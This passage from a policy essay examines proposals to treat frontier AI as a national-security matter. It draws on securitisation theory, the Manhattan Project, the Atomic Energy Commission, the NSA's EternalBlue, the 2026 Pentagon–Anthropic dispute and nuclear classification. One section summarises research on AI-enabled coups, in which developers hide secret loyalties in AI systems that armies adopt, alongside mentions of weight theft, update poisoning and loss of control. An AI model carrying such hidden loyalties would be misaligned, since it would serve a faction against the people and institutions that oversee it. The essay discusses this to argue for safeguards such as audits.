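# Governing AI as a security matter: the critique and the record of earlier technologies

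## What it means to treat AI as a security matter

Governments handle most new technologies through ordinary politics. Legislatures pass laws, civilian agencies write rules, courts hear complaints, and outsiders can read and dispute nearly all of it. With nuclear energy, encryption, satellites and parts of biology, governments instead gave military and intelligence agencies a large say and relied on secrecy, licences, criminal penalties and monitoring. Since 2024 several researchers and official bodies have proposed similar treatment for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 the US government began to apply some of it. Critics argue that these tools failed or did harm in the earlier cases, and that open scrutiny by independent outsiders works better.

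The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the first of these proposals appeared in early 2024, but it is far behind now. The leading US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a future system at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work, and superintelligence means one far more capable than people.

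### How a problem becomes a threat

Political scientists use the term securitisation for the move from ordinary politics to exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition of securitisation as a successful speech act that leads a political community to treat something "as an existential threat to a valued referent object", and so allows calls for urgent and exceptional measures.

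Securitisation begins when somebody with authority, the securitising actor, declares a threat to a referent object, the thing whose survival is at stake, which is usually the state. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, likens the declaration to a bet or a promise, because saying the words is itself an act. The declaration alone is only a "securitising move". Léonard and Kaunert explain that the issue counts as securitised once an audience accepts the move. That audience may be a parliament that approves funding or a public that tolerates restrictions. Its consent opens the way to measures that would normally meet resistance, such as secrecy or the suspension of usual procedures.

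In November 2024, a US congressional commission called for an AI "Manhattan Project". The commission was the securitising actor, America's position against China was the referent object, Congress was the audience, and a crash programme was the proposed measure. Congress was free to refuse. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) note in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that an issue can also become a security matter through practice, when officials handle it as a threat without first making such a request. The US steps of summer 2026 look more like this, since the administration acted without new legislation and the audience had little chance to accept or refuse them.

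The theory is compatible with the threat being real. Wæver, quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, describes security as a quality "not of threats but of their handling". In most countries road accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, yet governments respond to road accidents with speed limits and to terrorism with intelligence services. Showing that AI is dangerous therefore does not settle who should control it. A critic can believe that AI might help someone build a biological weapon and still oppose putting AI under an intelligence agency.

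Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of taking a danger seriously. A threat logic identifies an adversary and justifies secrecy and exceptional action, while a risk logic addresses the conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. Ordinary politics, in their scheme, weighs one good against others. They coded twenty-five American texts by officials, technical experts and journalists, and found that the two vocabularies were quite clearly separate. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. They conclude that the risk logic leads to more durable and cooperative policy, but the word counts cannot establish this because they don't measure what happened afterwards.

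The referent object can also be larger than a state. When it is all of humanity, scholars speak of macrosecuritisation, and much of the scientific writing on AI catastrophe takes this form. The national and global framings can coexist, but the first favours getting ahead of rivals while the second favours working with them. The political scientist Nathan Sears has studied this conflict in responses to earlier threats. Agreement may be hard to reach even when everyone uses the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from 2023 to 2025 and found that the European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. Their American texts predate the measures of 2026, which fit the market-minded description poorly.

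### Four proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI as a security matter in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Labs, cloud companies and the government would probably form a joint venture through defence contracts, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect outright nationalisation. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centres, keep the military uses for itself and let companies develop civilian products once the dangerous period had passed. Abroad, the United States would lead a close alliance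 of democracies and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Aschenbrenner insists that he is mainly predicting a government project to build superintelligence, which he says will happen whether anyone likes it or not. But he also advocates for it, calling it the only sane option. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon, and thinks a chief executive should no more control it than the nuclear arsenal. He also argues that a single project could be safer, because if it had a lead it could use some of it to be cautious, while competing companies may not slow down when a test result looks worrying. He admits that he is not confident the government would run the project competently. Congress knew nothing about the original Manhattan Project, and he wants to avoid repeating that, so he suggests that the Senate confirm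 the key officials.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) propose regulation in *Defense in Depth*, a plan by the small consultancy Gladstone AI. The State Department commissioned the plan but did not endorse it. It has five parts: interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain; preparation inside government for emergencies; public money for safety research; a new agency with licensing powers, backed by civil and criminal liability; and international law, with an agency to verify compliance. Harris and colleagues measure success by "breakout time", the time an outsider would need to train a model equal to the best existing one. In their worked example, they aim for a breakout time of eighteen months for a model like GPT-4.

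The plan's details are stricter than that outline. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, developers would need government permission to train and deploy models above a certain computing threshold, and training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The plan also urges the authorities to consider making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences. Mowshowitz's (2024) *On the Gladstone Report*, a detailed and fairly sympathetic review, describes emergency powers that range from suspending one company's licence to a general moratorium, with a right to sue afterwards if the government had no good reason. Mowshowitz objected to the thresholds. The forbidden tier in the plan's tables began at 10²⁵ operations, and by one estimate GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the ban would have covered a model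 already on sale. Gladstone replied that the numbers were only examples and the regulator should choose its own.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The report asks Congress to let the executive sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asks for a "DX rating", a defence priority that puts a project's orders ahead of others in suppliers' queues. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. These tools are meant to speed up AI development, whereas Gladstone's were meant to slow parts of it down. Both count as treating AI as a security matter, which is one reason people who argue about the subject are often arguing about different things.

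The fourth proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is by Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It recommends combining deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance; nonproliferation, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states; and competitiveness, which includes making advanced chips at home. The nonproliferation measures are the most specific. Governments would track chips as they track enriched uranium, with inventories, checks on shipments and location features in the chips. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and build in safeguards against malicious use, much as companies that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the commission's, because if Hendrycks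 and colleagues are right about deterrence, an openly declared American race to AGI is the kind of project that would invite sabotage.

### What worries the proponents

The theft of model weights comes up in almost every discussion of AI as a security matter. If China can copy the weights, an American lead is worth little, and so are American safety precautions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation into what a secure national project would require, states that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party). This is a judgement about spies, not a record of stolen models. In 2024, Mowshowitz found it odd that no stolen weights had turned up, and guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt to steal them. An attacker might reasonably wait until the models were more valuable, so the lack of known thefts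 by then is little reassurance.

The fear of misuse has firmer evidence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group did not need to steal weights, so better protection of weights would not have stopped it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities, and the announcement prompted the June executive order. RUSI is critical of the new measures but accepts that frontier AI warrants attention from security agencies in some respects.

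The case based on rivalry with China relies more on forecasts. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of its own system in the rush would endanger everyone. Gladstone gives loss of control the same weight as weapons. A reader who accepts these forecasts will find ordinary lawmaking too slow, as Harris and colleagues say.

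### The critics' thesis

The objections amount to five claims about what strict control does. Each is open to a test against the history of earlier technologies.

1. *It hides errors.* The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, objects that under the June order the same authority sets the standard and checks models against it, with nobody outside equipped to catch mistakes. If the claim is true, secret programmes should have concealed faults that outsiders spotted soon after they got access.
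2. *It fails to contain knowledge.* Gregory Allen, a policy expert whom TIME interviewed, wondered whether a ban on publishing weights would just move the work to Europe. The Gladstone team themselves concede that better algorithms may one day make control through chips impractical. But they want to buy time and do not promise permanent secrecy, so the fair measure is how long a control delayed its targets.
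3. *It burdens the honest.* Companies, universities and allied customers obey the rules, and spies and terrorists do not. Here the evidence would be a long list of legitimate work that stopped and a short list of adversaries who did.
4. *It concentrates power.* An official who can grant permission can also withhold it from enemies. Aschenbrenner would answer that private control concentrates power too, and with fewer checks. What matters, then, is whether courts and legislatures could actually correct the officials in past cases.
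5. *It provokes rivals.* A government that treats a technology as a weapon gives others a reason to do the same. This is the hardest of the five to test, because one has to know what the rivals would have done anyway.

A sixth complaint, made by Anton Leicht in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), is that calling a government takeover inevitable helps to bring it about, because others adjust their plans to the expected policy. He also thinks a takeover would be nearly impossible to reverse. Some groups have an incentive to make the prediction. Established labs would gain a barrier against newcomers, defence suppliers contracts, and safety advocates a hearing from Republicans who dislike regulating commerce. These incentives do not make the prediction false, and Leicht allows that an outside shock could push the government to act regardless.

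### Who objects, and to what

The people who make these claims would not agree on a replacement.

Critics who argue from civil liberties and the rule of law fear unchecked officials. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other, or that demands changes to what a model may say as a condition of release. The Center still wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

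Free-market critics worry about the effect on the AI industry. Leicht argues that American AI leads because private investors fund it and several labs compete, and that a security programme would weaken both. Mowshowitz, who supports licensing in principle, thinks the best argument against licensing is that governments reliably regulate badly, because lobbying distorts the rules before they are adopted and large companies later learn to use them to their advantage.

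The safety-minded critics share the proponents' fear of catastrophe. They expect military competition to make corner-cutting worse and secrecy to shut out the independent experts who might notice it. Leicht points out that once the important facts are classified, the government can tell any outside expert that he does not know what the systems can really do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who prefer managing risks to naming enemies, also belong to this group.

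Engineers who work on the safety of military and nuclear systems make almost the opposite complaint to free-market critics, who want less government altogether. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from the risk thresholds that Cold War engineers set for nuclear systems, which are still the standard for defence systems. They accuse AI labs of replacing these with weaker tests of their own. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, where both work, Heidy Khlaaf says that the military push for AI puts "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability". She argues in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that talk of an arms race with China helps companies avoid safety scrutiny in military work. She objects to the security framing because it lets unreliable products through, and she would like more of the discipline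 that Cold War engineers applied to nuclear systems.

### US steps in 2026

In March 2025 Leicht wrote that the United States was not securitising AI very much. That changed quickly, as the dates below, mostly from the Center for American Progress, show.

- **February:** the Department of Defense begins a dispute with Anthropic, which it moves to label a "supply chain risk".
- **2 June:** President Trump issues Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government an early look at "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability.
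- **12 June:** the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
- **26 June:** OpenAI, at the government's request, limits the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.
- **8 July:** the news site Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- **Early August:** the administration reportedly completes its "voluntary framework" for developers and declines to publish it.

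## Placing development under military or intelligence agencies

When a civilian agency develops or regulates a technology, a legislature normally sets the goals in a public law and funds the work through a public budget. People who object can testify, comment on draft rules or sue. Under a military or intelligence agency, the executive can set the goals in a classified order and pay for the work from a budget that few legislators see. Those who know enough to object usually hold security clearances, and they may lose their jobs or face prosecution if they go public.

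An agency can have this effect without owning the technology. The US Army ran the wartime atomic bomb programme, and industrial contractors did most of the building. In 2026 the Pentagon relies on models that private companies own, and it influences those companies through contracts and the threat to withdraw them. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner forecasts would fall between these two arrangements.

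### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb began with private lobbying. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and a small government committee began looking into uranium. It made little progress until encouraging calculations arrived from Britain. The Army Corps of Engineers then took over the work, which became the Manhattan Project. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that the project's security officers would have contacted anyone who had publicly called for an American bomb. He thinks secrecy shaped everything else about the project.

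Placing the Manhattan Project under the Army helped keep Congress out. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work. Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds. Several members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman, noticed how much labour and material the project was consuming, but officials turned them away. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House before he relented. The administration eventually told a small group of politicians about the project so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

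In December 1942 Vannevar Bush guessed that the atomic bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion. At its peak the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans, and most of them did not know what they were making. About 80 per cent of the money went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge that produced the fissile material, and only 4 per cent to the laboratory at Los Alamos. Secrecy did not necessarily cause the overrun, since nobody had built such plants before and public programmes also exceed their budgets. But secrecy meant that Bush had to satisfy only the president and a few politicians who had already agreed to help, whereas the managers of a public programme would have had to explain the fivefold increase to a legislature.

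The project's purpose also changed. The scientists started work because they feared a German bomb and wanted a deterrent. As the investment grew, the people in charge came to assume they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany had no serious production programme. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for this reason. A group of scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion in 1945, but senior officials never took their proposals seriously. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb.

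Open debate might well have led to the same decision, as a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings. But the people running the project never had to consult anyone else. They also gave little thought to what would come afterwards. The Secretary of War set up the Interim Committee on postwar questions only in May 1945. Wellerstein blames this haste and secrecy for the lack of a coherent American nuclear policy after the war, when officials wrongly believed that a single atomic "secret" would preserve their monopoly for years. Soviet spies had already infiltrated the project deeply.

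Wellerstein also calls the bomb a near-miraculous achievement, and he would accept another Manhattan Project against a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb seemed to be. Aschenbrenner believes that a rival's superintelligence is such a threat, so the two disagree about AI partly because they judge the danger differently. The German case should still worry Aschenbrenner, because the fear of a Nazi bomb was reasonable in 1939, but by the time it proved mistaken, the project had acquired another purpose.

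### From the Army to a civilian commission

War Department lawyers turned the Interim Committee's plan for peacetime into the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. A part-time commission would have controlled nearly all nuclear research and materials. Serving officers could have filled its top posts, the president would have had little power to remove its members, and people who broke its security rules would have faced long prison terms. Representative Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, tried to finish the hearings in a day. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to lobby against the bill, and their new organisation became the Federation of American Scientists. According to Wellerstein, Congress rejected the bill almost at once because of its insulated, military character.

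Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill that December. It gave control to an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five full-time civilians, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. President Truman supported the bill, but McMahon had to concede a military liaison committee that could challenge the AEC's decisions. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress also tightened the secrecy provisions and created the category of Restricted Data. Truman signed the bill in August 1946, and the AEC took over the Army's plants the following January.

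Even under civilian control, the AEC mainly made weapons in its early years, and it kept radiation experiments on people secret. But civilian control did change who could refuse the generals. When the military asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused and left them with the AEC.

The AEC ran into trouble because two of its duties conflicted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. An official who questioned a reactor's safety was therefore holding up the agency's promotion of nuclear power. In hearings that began in 1972 on whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories described doubts that the agency had played down. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory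 Commission and research, promotion and weapons to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Both successors were civilian, like the AEC itself, so the 1974 reform addressed a problem that McMahon's victory over the Army had not. The reform still left some problems unresolved. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 under the new regulator, which critics have often considered too close to the industry.

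### An agency that both attacks and defends

The National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar conflict. It breaks into foreign computers and also helps to protect American ones. When its staff discover a flaw in widely used software, they can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying, which leaves everyone exposed, including Americans.

The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue around a flaw in the file-sharing software of Microsoft Windows, and reportedly used it for more than five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of some of the agency's hacking tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April. In May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000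 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

Much of the damage fell on organisations that had not installed a two-month-old patch, and former officials said EternalBlue had produced exceptionally good intelligence. But the NSA had decided on its own, year after year, that the intelligence was worth the risk to everybody else, and the hospitals had no way to object. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama had recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm out of the agency. In 2016, the NSA merged it with the spying arm instead. Defenders of the merger say that people who know how to attack make the best defenders. They can point to January 2020, when the NSA publicly reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft.

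The same choice comes up more often when AI models can find such flaws. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, so its staff may be among the first to learn what a new model can break into. A civilian tester would have less reason to keep such a discovery quiet but might be slower to recognise its importance. The intelligence agencies' role has kept growing since the order. In October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence.

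### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, the Pentagon already had considerable influence over AI companies. Its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began over contract terms. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of them as undisputed.

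Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an eighteen-month vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

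On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to serve. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

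Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that the official justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to support. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but dropped that argument once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. It then said that the company might poison a future update, while conceding that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The day after the designation became final, the under secretary who had called Anthropic a threat wrote in an email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished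 Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another company.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, and it saw the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the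 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and one designation, while the other designation remains in force.

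The Pentagon's strongest argument is about accountability, not sabotage. An elected government answers for military decisions and its software suppliers do not, so officials can reasonably refuse to let a supplier decide which lawful missions its product may support. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker one for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. One judge restrained the officials within weeks, but an appeals court deferred to them on a closely related question. It helped Anthropic that the president and Hegseth announced their measures in public. A company that received a similar order in a classified letter would find it much harder to show that the motive was revenge.

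### The president's memorandum and the standard of safety

In June 2026 the Pentagon's demand for control over its suppliers became general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech, and it makes commanders and agency heads answerable for this. It gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court, and part of the policy is in a classified annex.

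*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen notes that the Biden administration had sent frontier models for voluntary testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body. The new policy brings testing inside the security agencies. Nguyen broadly approves of its approach to assurance but says it does not settle who decides what the military may do with AI, and he wants Congress to decide. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but he doubts whether this administration will respect the checks it has written down. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher,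 describing the references to civil liberties as lip service.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to military adoption of AI on safety grounds, drawing on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide how much of it to accept. In his view, democracies give some weight to the individual, so they treat disabling one person for a year as worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Military organisations and autocracies tend to consider only the total harm, which is the same in both cases.

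Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race pushes American policy towards considering only the overall outcome. Once officials believe that falling behind China is the worst thing that could happen, they can justify many accidents that harm soldiers and civilians. The armed forces would then adopt unreliable systems with faults an adversary could exploit, so rushing would weaken the country. Military standards also influence civilian ones, so the damage could spread to civilian systems.

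Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence is mostly about how developers and officials reason, and they do not show that accidents have become more common. Starr's career also shows that a military programme can produce good safety engineering. On paper, NSPM-11 calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and it orders the agencies to develop standard tests, but it sets no numerical limit like the one Starr proposed. It also makes the same agencies responsible for putting AI into use quickly and for judging whether it is safe, which is close to the arrangement Congress ended at the AEC. In the Anthropic dispute, the company said its product was not ready for autonomous weapons, and the customer wanted the restriction removed. That fits Khlaaf and Myers West's fears quite well, although they would not want a company to set the limit either.

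### A single national project

Aschenbrenner's proposal would go much further than contracts by bringing the leading developers into one project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed it. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might make China race harder. It would have fewer sites to guard but give thieves more reason to attack it. Its clearest effect would be to concentrate power, because whoever controlled a project with no domestic competitor would have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

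Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why that advantage could be dangerous. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. A leader might openly build systems that obey him alone, or a developer might hide such a loyalty in systems that the army later adopts. A small group might also keep the best models to itself and use them to plan a coup. Forethought recommends independent audits for hidden loyalties, rules against building systems that serve one person, and access to powerful models for several institutions.

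A company's chief executive could do several of these things too, so the argument does not simply favour private ownership. Some people support nationalisation because they distrust the companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders of both firms promised to develop AI more responsibly than Google or Meta would. They believe that market incentives then turned both into ordinary corporate giants that guard their investors' interests. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist and longtime critic of the security agencies, also made a case for nationalisation in October 2026. People who object to billionaires controlling AI may also object to the Pentagon controlling it, and the AEC showed that public ownership need not mean military ownership.

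The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* makes the free-market case against nationalisation, predicting that it would bring licensing and lengthy reviews, favour established firms and end in a regulated monopoly, with political favouritism deciding who benefits. Some leading AI companies were almost unknown a few years ago, and the institute doubts that new ones could emerge under central control.

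The Anthropic dispute offers some evidence on whether competition limits the government's power. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse the Pentagon's terms, publish its reasons and go to court. Inside a single state project, its engineers could have done little more than resign, as Rotblat did. But the refusal did not prevent anything by itself, because competition also gave the Pentagon alternatives. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon turned to them.

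The risk of theft is probably the best argument for state control. A company can't be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service alone, and only governments can vet staff against secret files or retaliate against the thieves. Yet Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite some of the strictest security in American history, and the NSA lost its EternalBlue hacking tool. Government custody may well be safer than what companies manage today, but theft would still be possible.

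The government can also help protect models without owning them. The White House memorandum orders the security agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, predicted in 2024 that Washington would prefer such partial measures. It called the result "soft nationalisation", meaning companies stay private while the government gains control over them through contracts, rules and security requirements. Events in 2026 have so far followed this forecast more closely than Aschenbrenner's. A gradual takeover of this kind leaves several developers in business, but there is no single point at which Congress would vote on it.

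## Classification and what it hides

When a military or intelligence agency takes charge of a technology, it usually classifies much of what outsiders would need to judge its work. The basic American rules come from an executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009. It lets an authorised official classify information that the government owns or controls if its release could damage national security. The official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how bad the damage would be, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it. Anyone who summarises a secret has to mark the new document the same way, so one decision can produce thousands of classified pages. Most secrets expire within 25 years unless an agency claims an exemption. The order forbids officials to classify information merely to hide lawbreaking or error, or to avoid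 embarrassment.

The rule for nuclear information is stricter. Restricted Data, a category Congress created in 1946, covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on the use of that material to generate energy. A fact in these areas is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". With inventions outside the nuclear field, an official must at least look at the patent application before imposing secrecy. Restricted Data needs no such decision, and it stays secret until officials release it. On the government's reading, even a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books has produced Restricted Data and may not publish it.

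No American law makes AI research classified from the moment it is created. Under Executive Order 14409, the government has classified its own test of AI models, but this covers far less than Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. The nuclear programme is still the best place to check whether secrecy hides errors and whether it keeps information secret, because it has the longest history of secrecy around a technology with both civilian and military uses.

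### What secrecy concealed

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that safe limits could be set for plant workers. In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which went through the surviving papers. *The AEC's Reaction*, part of the committee's 1995 report, covers what officials did when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inherited the experiments from the Army.

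In December 1946 an Army medical officer, Hymer Friedell, recommended declassifying a paper on two of the patients because he thought it revealed nothing that the rules protected. The AEC's declassification officer overruled him on 28 February 1947. He wrote that the paper would have "a very poor effect on the public" and that, unless somebody had obtained the right legal documents, it exposed the doctors and the government to "a devastating lawsuit". In March the head of the AEC's medical division also cited the legal problem, and the AEC reclassified the paper. That summer, scientists at the Argonne laboratory argued that releasing it would not harm the national interest, but the AEC refused again. By then an AEC colonel, O. G. Haywood, had instructed officials, in a memorandum of 17 April 1947, to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public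 opinion or result in legal suits".

In the same year the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set decent rules for future experiments, including a prospect of benefit to the patient and written consent. The earlier injections had met neither requirement. No written record showed that those patients had consented, although one of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that his had agreed orally. As ACHRE expl
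ains, the AEC would declassify only experiments that met the new standard, so the rules became a reason to keep the earlier injections secret.

A full report on the injections, finished in 1950, became the basis of plutonium safety procedures across the industry. The public could not get it until 1971, so for two decades workers relied on safety limits whose evidence no outsider could check. A congressional report described the experiments in 1986, but few people took notice, which suggests that secrecy was not the only reason they stayed little known. The *Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the patients by name in 1993, and the government settled with a dozen families three years later.

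Concealment went further in the Soviet Union. In April 1979 dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, fell ill with anthrax, and at least 66 of them died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons four years earlier, so evidence of a weapons program would have exposed a violation. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the meat explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible.

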